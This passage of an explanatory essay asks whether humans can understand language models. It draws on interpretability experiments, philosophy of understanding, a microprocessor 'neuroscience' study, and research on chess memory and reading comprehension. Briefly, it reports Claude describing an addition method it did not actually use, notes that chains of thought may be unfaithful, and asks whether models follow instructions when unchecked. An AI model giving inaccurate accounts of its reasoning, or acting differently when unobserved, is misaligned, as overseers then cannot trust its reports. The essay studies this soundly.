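# Whether humans can understand advanced AI systems, and what background they would need

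## What there is to understand in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic process called training adjusts these weights. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks known as language models, which developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers can copy every weight in a model and record every intermediate result while it runs, but they still cannot explain in full how it arrives at what it writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, states that the inner workings of such models "remain poorly understood". Researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to change this by examining networks from the inside.

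Neural networks may be hard to understand because people lack the background, meaning the facts, concepts and trained skills that a person must already have for an explanation to make sense. In 1850 no physicist could say why the Sun shines, because nobody yet had the concept of nuclear fusion. A student who knows the concept can follow the explanation in an afternoon. But the difficulty with neural networks may be more fundamental than missing background.

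### How training makes a network

Researchers call a network's small computing units neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result after a simple adjustment. For example, if a neuron receives 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.3, or 0.7. A common adjustment turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this neuron passes on 0.7. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be negative and the neuron would pass on zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. In a network that recognises images, the early layers might respond to edges and simple shapes, and later ones to faces or whole objects.

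None of this arithmetic is hard. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which are set by training. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a large language model can have billions or even trillions of weights, and they start out random. The model receives a snippet of text and guesses the next word. A separate algorithm works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the correct word more likely, and adjusts the weight in that direction. This happens trillions of times. Developers then train the model further on narrower material. They may give it worked examples from one field, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a check shows to be correct. In this later stage, many recent models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought.

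People can write the rules for some tasks themselves, but other tasks have proved much harder. The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have said what every number in it meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, draw this contrast in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. Machine vision is one of the harder tasks. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, recalls that in the 1960s almost nobody realised it would be difficult, because people are so good at seeing. Even finding the edges of objects in a picture is hard, because some of the most important edges do not show up as changes in brightness, while any textured surface produces many false ones. People can see well without being able to state the rules they use, and fluent speakers are in much the same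 position with language.

Developers choose a neural network's general layout, learning algorithm and training material. But *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that they do not typically choose the final values of the network's weights. They therefore do not wholly decide how the network solves its problem. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says that the company's researchers design the rules of training, while the specific behaviours emerge. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared this in Quanta Magazine to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

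### One prompt, step by step

An example shows which parts of the process people know in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin".

The program begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing each with a number from a fixed list. The pieces often don't match grammatical units. For example, one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which it replaces with 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The program then uses each number to look up a long list of numbers, set during training, which one can think of as encoding what the token might mean.

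Two kinds of layer then update the lists in turn. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" appeared earlier. The other layers consist of neurons like the one above and work on each position separately. The prediction comes from the last position, here the word "is", so attention has to move the relevant information about "capital" and "Dallas" there. A final step turns the list at that position into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. "Austin" gets a high probability, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

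An engineer could have written those two paragraphs before training began, and they hold for every prompt, but they do not explain why the model answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside the trained model, where they found a pattern of activity that stood for Texas. When they suppressed it and switched on the pattern for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use Texas as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside it. Training produced this step without anyone programming it, and it took an experiment to discover it. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

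### Four things a person might want to understand

People who say that nobody understands AI may be referring to any of several things, some of which are much better understood than others.

The training procedure is the best understood part. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of code that trains and runs a small language model. A good student can read and understand it. Large models need much more engineering, but he says all of it is for efficiency.

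The mechanism is whatever procedure the trained weights carry out, and it is much harder to understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that they can define a network for recognising objects in under 100 lines and teach those lines to students. Yet neither they nor anyone they know can say how the trained version tells a cat from a dog, even though they can compute anything they like about it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a comparison with biology, where the basic principles of evolution are simple but the organisms it produces are not. Understanding natural selection, for example, would not be enough to work out how a kidney functions.

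A person might also want to know only why a model gave one particular answer, such as Austin. This is easier than understanding the whole model, but explanations of single answers don't easily add up to that larger understanding. Researchers have found that models follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that Quanta Magazine describes as seemingly arbitrary. An explanation of the Dallas answer may therefore not hold for another city.

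The last thing to understand is the system's general behavior, such as how often it makes things up or whether it follows its instructions when nobody is checking. People can learn a good deal about this by watching the system, just as they learn a colleague's habits without knowing any neuroscience. But what they learn may not hold in kinds of situations they haven't watched.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) makes some of the same distinctions. It separates opacity in training from opacity in inference, the use of a trained model, and treats the overall logic of the model as another problem. The mechanism is the most valuable of the four to understand. Someone who understood it could work out why the system gave a particular answer and, if they knew what situations it would meet, how it would behave in them.

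### Three levels of description

We can also describe a mechanism in more than one way. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that a full account of any information-processing system has to cover three levels: what the system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure.

A pocket calculator makes this concrete. At the computational level, it adds. The account at this level is the theory of addition, which includes such facts as that the order of the numbers makes no difference and that adding zero changes nothing. At the algorithmic level there is a procedure. To add 36 and 59, the calculator might take the last digits first, get 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. At the level of implementation there are wires and transistors. (Marr himself used a supermarket cash register, and the University of Edinburgh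 course page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives its three levels in just these terms.)

Understanding one level does not mean understanding the others. A calculator that works in binary computes the same sums as the schoolbook method but by different steps, and an abacus can follow the schoolbook steps with beads. Examining the parts does not reveal the procedure either. Marr remarked that anyone who records the behaviour of single elements in an ordinary computer is unlikely to work out what a given element is doing.

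Nobody can predict what language models will be able to do from what is known about how they are built. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand the chips, that the software spells out the series of multiplications, and that the developers themselves set the training objective. But the multiplications describe a model's procedure only in the way that "switch these transistors" describes how a computer adds. Researchers lack a description of the model's higher-level steps, comparable to "carry the 1" in addition.

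Addition shows how large that gap can be. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum roughly, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. The model computes the same thing as the calculator, but in a quite different way. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. A chain of thought is also a product of the mechanism, so it may or may not be faithful, meaning that it matches what the system actually computes.

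Most of the difficulty lies at the algorithmic level. A good illustration from Yudkowsky and Soares is a car's differential, the part that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be true but wouldn't help them.

### The question, and four ways the answer could be no

Suppose a person had all the background needed to follow an explanation of a trained network's mechanism. Could that person understand the mechanism? Understanding it here means knowing why it works as it does, well enough to explain it, predict what it will do in new cases, and say what would change if a part changed. Nobody understands a large language model this well today, but that doesn't settle the question, because nobody has the background either. The answer could still be no in four ways.

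1. The concepts are missing. Lillicrap and Kording think there may be an "intermediate language", somewhere between the training code and the raw weights, that would describe a trained network compactly. They also propose a test for it: with such a language, programmers could write a powerful image recogniser directly and skip the training. In 2019 nobody had one.
2. Learning the concepts takes too long. They exist and a person could master each of them, but there are more than fit into a working life.
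3. The human mind has a limit. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this too: perhaps no human can ever understand such a network, while some future superhuman system could.
4. Every complete explanation is too long. Each line of it may be easy, but a network that deals with the world has to store a vast number of particulars. Lillicrap and Kording's example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No principle yields these facts, so an explanation can only list them.

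If the concepts needed to understand a system are missing or take too long to learn, nobody can supply the background, and we don't know what a person who had it could understand. Research and better teaching might remove these obstacles. But if the human mind is too limited, or the full explanation is too long to follow, even a person with that background would fail. Research and teaching could then at best help people understand some of the system's parts or behaviours, but not the whole system.

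The answer also depends on whether "humans" means any person, the best expert, or a whole community of researchers. Zednik builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque only relative to a particular agent at a particular time, when that agent does not know everything relevant about how it works. A program that scores loan applications can thus be opaque to the applicant and transparent to the engineer. Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity, for systems that an agent cannot come to know, and Zednik reads even this as a practical matter of time, money and computing power.

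Whether humans can understand a neural network can depend on whether "humans" means most people, a few specialists, or a community. If understanding the mechanism took fifteen years of study, a few specialists could do it but most people could not. If it took a hundred years, no specialist could do it alone, but a community that divided the work perhaps could. Such a community could also maintain an explanation a million pages long, with each member knowing a few hundred pages. Whether the community would then understand the network, or only have a lot of information about it, depends on what understanding requires.

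## The difference between having information and understanding

A tide table contains information about the time and height of every high tide at one harbour for a year. A sailor who has good reason to trust the table can look up today's entry and know that high tide is at 4:15. But the sailor can't learn from the table why the sea rises and falls. Someone who understands the tides sees how the moon's gravity produces them, and could work out that they would be weaker if the moon were further away.

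Information is a record of facts, whether or not anyone has read it. On the traditional definition, a person knows something when it is true and they believe it on good grounds. Understanding means grasping why something is so or how it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), knowledge can be easy to get and can come in isolated pieces. A person can look outside and know that it is raining without knowing what causes rain. Understanding is usually harder to get because it involves connections between things.

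With neural networks, researchers already have the information. Philosophers disagree about what more a person needs in order to understand something, and their answers affect what it would take to understand a network.

### What understanding adds to the facts

Philosophers who study knowledge largely neglected understanding until the end of the twentieth century. Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig, who helped revive the subject, both argue that understanding means grasping how pieces of information fit together. Kvanvig's example is a book chapter on how the Comanches came to dominate the southern plains of North America. A reader could memorise every fact in the chapter, but would understand the Comanches' dominance only by seeing how some of those facts explain it.

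Zagzebski also thinks that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it, and that people can trust this awareness more than almost any other state of mind. Grimm (2006) gives a counterexample in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* Suppose you find your refrigerator dark and warm, notice that the cord is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. In fact, a short circuit broke it, and someone then unplugged it for fear of fire. You feel exactly as you would if the unplugged cord were the cause.

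Kvanvig accepts that understanding requires true beliefs, but he doesn't think it matters how a person came by them. A reader who happens to pick the one accurate book from a shelf of false ones can still understand the Comanches. Grimm agrees that this kind of luck is compatible with understanding, but he thinks a bad source is not. If an author invented claims that all happened to be true, a reader who pieced them together would have a coherent story but no real connection to the Comanches. Similarly, a researcher whose unreliable method once gave the right explanation of a neural network would have no reason to rely on the next explanation it gave.

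In Grimm's account, people who understand something grasp how one thing depends on another. He describes taking his car to a garage because none of the gauges work. The mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He now has excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but he has no idea how it could have this effect. More statements of the same kind might not help. A student can accept every step of a proof on a teacher's word, and a computer can check every step, without the student seeing why the theorem is true. A better test, which Grimm borrows from the philosopher James Woodward, is whether a person can say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who sees that the gauges get their power through the switch can say that a gauge with its own battery would still work.

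Alison Hills describes a similar ability, which she thinks of as control over the relationship between a fact and the reason for it. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm discusses her example of someone who learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. If this is true, the person knows both the conclusion and the reason. But they may not know what to say when asked about fish, or about animals that live in better conditions.

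The philosopher of science Henk de Regt considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, a person who understands how gases behave can say that pressure will build up in a sealed can in a fire, without calculating how much. Chirimuuta (2018) points out in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that, on this view, a theory may be intelligible to scientists with one set of skills and background but not to others.

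Zagzebski and Kvanvig describe what happens in a person's mind, which is hard for others to check. Grimm, Hills and de Regt describe things the person can do, so their accounts are more useful for testing whether someone understands a network.

### The view that understanding is just more knowledge

Some philosophers think all this makes understanding sound more special than it is. Peter Lipton wrote that understanding is "not some sort of super-knowledge, but simply more knowledge ...". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments for this view. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to tell if it turns green. Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists use them whenever they test an explanation and rule out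 a worse one.

The Volkswagen example seems to show that Lipton's view is wrong, because Grimm knew the cause and still didn't understand. Lipton's defenders could answer that Grimm only lacked further knowledge, about how electricity reaches the gauges. But he could have accepted that on the mechanic's word too, and still not have understood.

Grimm nevertheless sides with Lipton, because he thinks there are two ways to know a cause. One is to accept a true statement about it from a reliable source. The other is to see how a change in the cause would change the effect, and only this amounts to understanding. If he is right, the two sides mostly disagree about how much the word "knowledge" covers. Either way, a person who has only accepted the statement still has something to learn.

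### Reciting, being told and predicting

On all of the accounts above, a pupil who has memorised a correct explanation of the tides but can only repeat it doesn't understand the tides, even if the pupil knows that the explanation is true. A teacher can test for understanding by asking something the explanation doesn't cover, such as what the tides would be like on a planet with two moons. A pupil who understands can at least begin to answer.

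It is harder to say whether someone understands why something happened when an expert has told them the cause. In an example by Duncan Pritchard, which Grimm adapts, a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard thinks the boy now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

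Grimm replies that it depends on what the boy does with the information. If he sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands much more. Grimm compares this to chopping onions. Most people understand that the onions are making their eyes water. A chemist also knows which sulphur compounds are responsible, and so can say what would happen with another vegetable that contained them. If understanding required the chemist's knowledge, it could just as well require explaining the compounds in terms of basic physics, and hardly anyone would understand anything. This is a good argument for treating understanding as a matter of degree, and it suggests measuring understanding by how many questions about changed circumstances a person can answer.

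The boy's case is part of a wider dispute about whether people can pass on understanding by telling. Myles Burnyeat argued that they can't, at least not in the way they pass on knowledge. A teacher can explain how diabetes works without the students understanding it. Zagzebski thinks each person has to grasp something first-hand to understand it, and Hills compares understanding to a skill, which nobody can acquire just by listening.

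But sometimes telling works well. If you arrive late for a meeting and say "traffic", the other person immediately understands why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who think understanding can pass between people say this works because the listener already has the right "conceptual scaffolding", which here is knowledge of roads, cars and rush hours. They also point out that people pass on knowledge all the time, even though nobody can believe something on another person's behalf.

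Each side seems right about its own examples. One word can be enough for a listener who has the background and is missing only one piece, but a listener without the background can only remember the explanation without understanding it. If an expert or an AI system one day produced a correct explanation of a neural network, whether people understood it would likewise depend on their background.

A person can also predict well without knowing why the predictions are right. Chicken sexers can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. De Regt and Dennis Dieks argue that an oracle that predicted every observation perfectly would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions come about.

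Chirimuuta finds a real version of this problem in neuroscience, in programs that use signals from the brain's motor cortex to move a robotic arm or a cursor. One method from 1986 assumed a simple relationship between the activity of each brain cell and the direction the person meant to move. Scientists could easily follow it and used it for nearly three decades, although they now think its assumptions are false. Newer programs predict better, but they are harder to follow and contribute less to understanding the brain.

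Others give prediction a larger role. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes that someone understands a feature of a system if they have an internal model that captures real regularities in it and yields reliable predictions that don't come from luck or memorisation. An experienced chicken sexer might meet this definition. But Freeborn made it undemanding so that it could apply to machines as well as people, and doesn't claim that it covers the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

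Being able to predict a neural network's behaviour is too weak a test of whether people understand its mechanism. Someone who has used a language model for years may have learned real regularities in its behaviour, and may predict it well, without knowing what produces them. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, likewise treats prediction and explanation as separate scientific projects, though researchers often pursue them together.

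### Complete information about a computer chip

Scientists have tested whether researchers with complete information about a system can come to understand it. The idea began as a thought experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that all the ones with display problems have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still can't explain how a computer works.

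Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real version of this study on the MOS 6502, a processor that powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the bare chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated the first ten seconds of each.

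Jonas and Kording chose a chip because engineers already know how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The addition is done by an adder, a circuit made of simpler circuits called logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Most computer science students learn this explanation. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce a similar one.

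Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game still reached its first picture. They found 1,565 transistors that made no difference when disabled and 1,560 that were necessary for all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to find that some of the 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors. They doubt that the results would carry over to other games.

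Other methods found patterns that were real but unhelpful. A program that sorted some of the transistors by their connections picked out one group that stores values and another that controls the registers, but this fell far short of explaining how the processor works. Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors whose switching followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as neuroscientists look for brain cells that respond to light. They found several with a strong relationship, but they knew from the chip's design that the five they displayed had no direct connection with brightness.

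They also studied how transistors behave together. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, which suggested that transistors act independently, but this assumption failed badly for groups of 64. The average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain. Neuroscientists often treat such rhythms as clues to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation.

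Two more methods came somewhat closer. One checks whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The last method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some matched the clock that synchronizes the chip, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but a researcher who found them would still not know what the chip does with the data it reads.

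Jonas and Kording conclude that methods like these may not produce understanding, regardless of the amount of data. Students learn to understand the chip every year, so Jonas and Kording don't conclude that it is too hard to understand. They think it would have helped to control exactly which instructions the chip was running, so that they could study one operation at a time, and to have better theories and methods that look for a hierarchy of parts. If they had known only that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

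### What critics of the experiment said

Results from the chip may not apply to brains, which evolved rather than being designed and are much more complex. Jonas and Kording accept this and warn against generalising too far, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and researchers can change any part of it.

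A second response is that they used too crude a version of the damage method. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a very small network to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. They then removed its parts one at a time. Removing one neuron, with all 11 of its connections, made little difference. Strangely, removing only one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than removing anything else.

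To resolve this, Fakhar and Hilgetag removed parts in many different combinations and averaged each part's effect across them. This showed that the neuron was the most important one in the network, because of its loop. They are right that damaging one part at a time can mislead, and their method is better, but it only ranks the parts by importance. They had to examine the network's workings separately to find out what the important parts did.

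*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) raises the separate problem that researchers have no agreed definition of success. Jonas and Kording judged their results against what engineers know, but nobody can do this with a brain. The paper looks for a formal definition and points out that copying a circuit's inputs and outputs isn't enough, since this leaves out how the circuit does the computation.

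According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and more data could not have replaced it. This fits what Jonas and Kording say about adders, and it seems to be the most important lesson for neural networks. The chip is baffling to someone who has only the recordings, but it becomes clear once they take a course in computer design, which gives them background that makes much of the data unnecessary.

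As with the chip, researchers can record everything in a neural network and change any part of it. They can also choose the input freely, which gives them some of the control that Jonas and Kording wanted. But nobody has a textbook with the correct explanation of a language model, so a researcher who finds a pattern like the chip's clock signal can't look up whether it is central or a by-product.

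### Why people overrate their understanding

People can't rely on their own sense of how well they understand a mechanism. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After that, they rated their understanding again.

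People rated themselves higher before they tried to explain the items than afterwards. They also overestimated themselves, but by less, on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Later studies found the same illusion in children and in experts.

One explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they face. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may therefore confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. This mistake is easy to make with language models, since a person can become very good at using one without learning anything about its mechanism.

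*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding of something just after someone explains it to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI about, and predicts that this illusion will grow as getting answers becomes easier.

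These findings count against Zagzebski's confidence in the sense of understanding. They fit better with de Regt, who argues that the "aha!" feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. They don't show that people who overrate their understanding understand nothing, or that a person has to understand everything. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete and recommends tools that make the gaps visible, such as preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans and predictions before they run a study.

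### A practical test

A tester can check whether a person understands any mechanism by asking them to predict the result of a change they have never seen tried, such as a new kind of input or a disabled part. The person writes down what will happen and why, without running the system, and the tester then makes the change and checks the answer. After several changes of different kinds, the tester compares the person's score with that of someone who has only watched the system work. If the person does no better, the explanation added nothing to what anyone could learn by watching.

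The prediction and the reason both matter. A chicken sexer would predict well without being able to say why, while a pupil who had memorised a textbook could give reasons but not use them to predict. In practice a short test is often enough, because in people these abilities usually go together. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, note that someone who can explain a thing well can usually also predict it, control it and diagnose its faults. They warn that this doesn't hold for language models, so a fluent explanation from an AI system is much weaker evidence that it understands.

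On the MOS 6502, the test would distinguish between two people who both know that a certain transistor is necessary for *Donkey Kong*. The first has only the results of the damage experiment and can't predict what will happen in a fourth game. The second knows that the transistor is part of the adder, and can predict that any program will go wrong when it does an addition that uses that part. The second person could probably also repair the chip. Being able to repair a radio was Lazebnik's standard for understanding it in a 2002 essay that inspired Jonas and Kording.

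The Anthropic researchers who swapped Texas for California inside Claude ran something close to this test, and the model's answer changed as their explanation implied. This is good evidence that they understood part of what the model does with one prompt. To show that they understood how it recalls capitals in general, they would have to predict the results of similar changes for many other prompts, including some they had not studied.

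A team can take the test too. No single member has to know the answer, but together they must be able to work it out from what each of them knows. If they can only hand over the relevant pages of their records, they have the information but don't yet understand the system.

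## How prior knowledge makes comprehension possible

Two people can read the same page with equal care and only one may understand it, often because the other lacks background knowledge. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested the effects of background knowledge in experiments with chess players, schoolchildren and physics students. Their results help explain why complete recordings of the MOS 6502 made so little sense to anyone who hadn't learned how computers are designed.

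### Working memory and chunks

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and it can't hold much. Few people could repeat the twelve digits 106614921789 after hearing them once. But someone who recognises the dates of the Norman Conquest, Columbus's first voyage and the French Revolution has only three things to remember. Psychologists call each of these a chunk, a group of items that a person has learned to store as one. Working memory has room for only a few chunks, but a chunk can be large because its contents are in long-term memory.

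The best-known evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters don't consider more moves than weaker players, and may consider fewer. But they could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly, which weaker players couldn't. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner, using positions from the middle of real games with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After five seconds they hid the position, and the player tried to rebuild it on an empty board. At the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four.

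To check whether the master simply had a better memory, Chase and Simon also arranged the pieces at random. On these boards the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's memory was better only for arrangements that made sense as chess.

In Chase and Simon's explanation, the master saw a few familiar groups, or chunks, where the beginner saw two dozen separate pieces. If working memory has room for about five chunks, and a master can remember 20 pieces or more, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. To find out what was in the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed players copying a position that stayed in view, and noted which pieces a player put down after a single glance. These pieces were usually related, for example as a row of pawns or as neighbours of the same colour that defended each other. Pieces placed just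 before and just after a new glance were related hardly more often than chance would predict. In the memory test, pauses of more than two seconds divided the pieces in much the same way. Chase and Simon suggest that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to fetch the contents from long-term memory.

Three players is a very small sample, but the main result has held up well. The finding about random boards needed correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that the strongest group beat the weakest on random boards in 12 of 13 comparisons from various experiments. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. The advantage is small. For every 400 rating points, a player recalls about one extra piece on random boards, compared with about five on real positions. Chunks can explain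 this too, because a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by accident and a master knows more patterns. A later study from the same research programme, *Expert Chess Memory*, confirmed the two-second boundary between chunks but found that masters used much larger chunks than the master of 1973. It therefore extended the theory to include large structures in long-term memory called templates.

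Chunks help people understand things as well as remember them. To see how one thing depends on another, a person has to keep both in mind at once, along with the connection between them. An engineer can think about the 6502's adder, registers and clock together because each is one chunk. Someone who has to think of the adder as a collection of transistors will run out of working memory before getting to the registers. The engineer's working memory needn't be any larger than that person's. Gobet and Simon note that the few studies of chess players' general mental abilities found no superiority outside chess, except in one player who was also a memory expert.

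### What a text leaves out

Background knowledge also supplies what a writer leaves out. If you read that Anna dropped a glass and went to find a broom, you know without being told that the glass broke. You fill the gap using organised knowledge about glasses, floors and brooms. Psychologists call a body of knowledge like this a schema.

In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson wrote passages with missing details that ordinary readers couldn't fill in. *Some context on context* (Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn, 2020) reprints one that describes a procedure as "actually quite simple." You arrange things into groups, go somewhere else if you lack facilities, and take care not to do too many at once. Every word is familiar, but most people can't tell what is being described until they learn that the passage is about washing clothes. Then they realize that the groups are piles of laundry and the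 missing facility is a washing machine.

According to the teaching site InThinking, the experiment had 52 participants in three groups. One group learned the topic before hearing the passage, another learned it afterwards, and the third, with 17 people, never learned it. The first group recalled about six of the passage's 18 ideas, while each of the other groups recalled fewer than three on average. The first group also found the passage much easier to understand.

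The people who learned the topic after the passage, but before they had to recall it, knew as much about laundry as anyone else. If knowing the topic only helped people guess at things they had forgotten, it should have helped this group too. It didn't, so background knowledge seems to help only if something brings it to mind while a person is taking the material in.

Another of their passages mentions balloons that might pop, a closed window and a string that could break. It makes sense only to someone who has seen a picture of a man serenading a woman in a tall building, with balloons holding his loudspeaker up to her window. Readers have no existing schema for this scene, so the picture had to provide one. It worked as well as the laundry title, which suggests that people can sometimes acquire the background they need in a few seconds. As with the title, seeing the picture afterwards didn't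 help.

Psychologists have since repeated these results with the same passages. But Bransford and Johnson made the passages vague on purpose, and writers usually name their subject. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn also point out that knowing the topic would be little use to someone who didn't know the words.

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, used a more natural text, a 625-word account of half an inning of baseball. They gave a test of baseball knowledge to all 624 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades of a school in Wisconsin, and chose 64 of them for four groups of 16. The good readers had scored above the 70th percentile on a comprehension test and the poor readers below the 30th, and the same cut-offs separated high from low knowledge of baseball. Each pupil read the story in five parts. After each part they acted it out with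 wooden players on a model field and retold it in their own words. The average scores were:

| Reading ability | Baseball knowledge | Correct moves (out of 40) | Ideas retold (out of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | 31.4 | 131.5 |
| Poor | High | 27.5 | 113.8 |
| Good | Low | 18.8 | 68.4 |
| Poor | Low | 13.9 | 48.4 |

Recht and Leslie found that poor readers who knew baseball understood a passage about the game far better than good readers who didn't. Reading ability made no statistically significant difference, and they concluded that knowledge can compensate for generally low reading ability.

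Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn think we can't conclude anything from the study about the importance of reading skill. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, and groups of 16 are too small to detect a modest one. Recht and Leslie also left out pupils with very weak vocabulary, so the children who really struggle to read words weren't in the experiment. The pupils who took part could ask for help with unfamiliar words.

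These are good objections to the claim about reading skill. But Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn go too far in saying that the groups didn't differ in reading skill, since the groups' comprehension scores were far apart. The table shows good readers somewhat ahead at each level of knowledge, and a larger study might well have found that this difference wasn't due to chance. The critics don't dispute the effect of baseball knowledge, which they call huge. Readers who knew a lot about baseball retold over 60 more ideas than those who knew little, while good readers retold at most about 20 more than poor readers.

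Another weakness is that Recht and Leslie couldn't control which children knew about baseball. Children who know a lot about it probably also like it, and may have paid more attention to the story. The laundry experiment doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters controlled who learned the topic and when. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that background knowledge improves comprehension. Wexler writes in *Yes, There Is Evidence that Building Knowledge Boosts Reading Comprehension* that the effect of knowing a topic is so well established that studies of other questions routinely account for it. It has been harder to show that teaching children more about the world makes them better readers in general.

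### Seeing what matters

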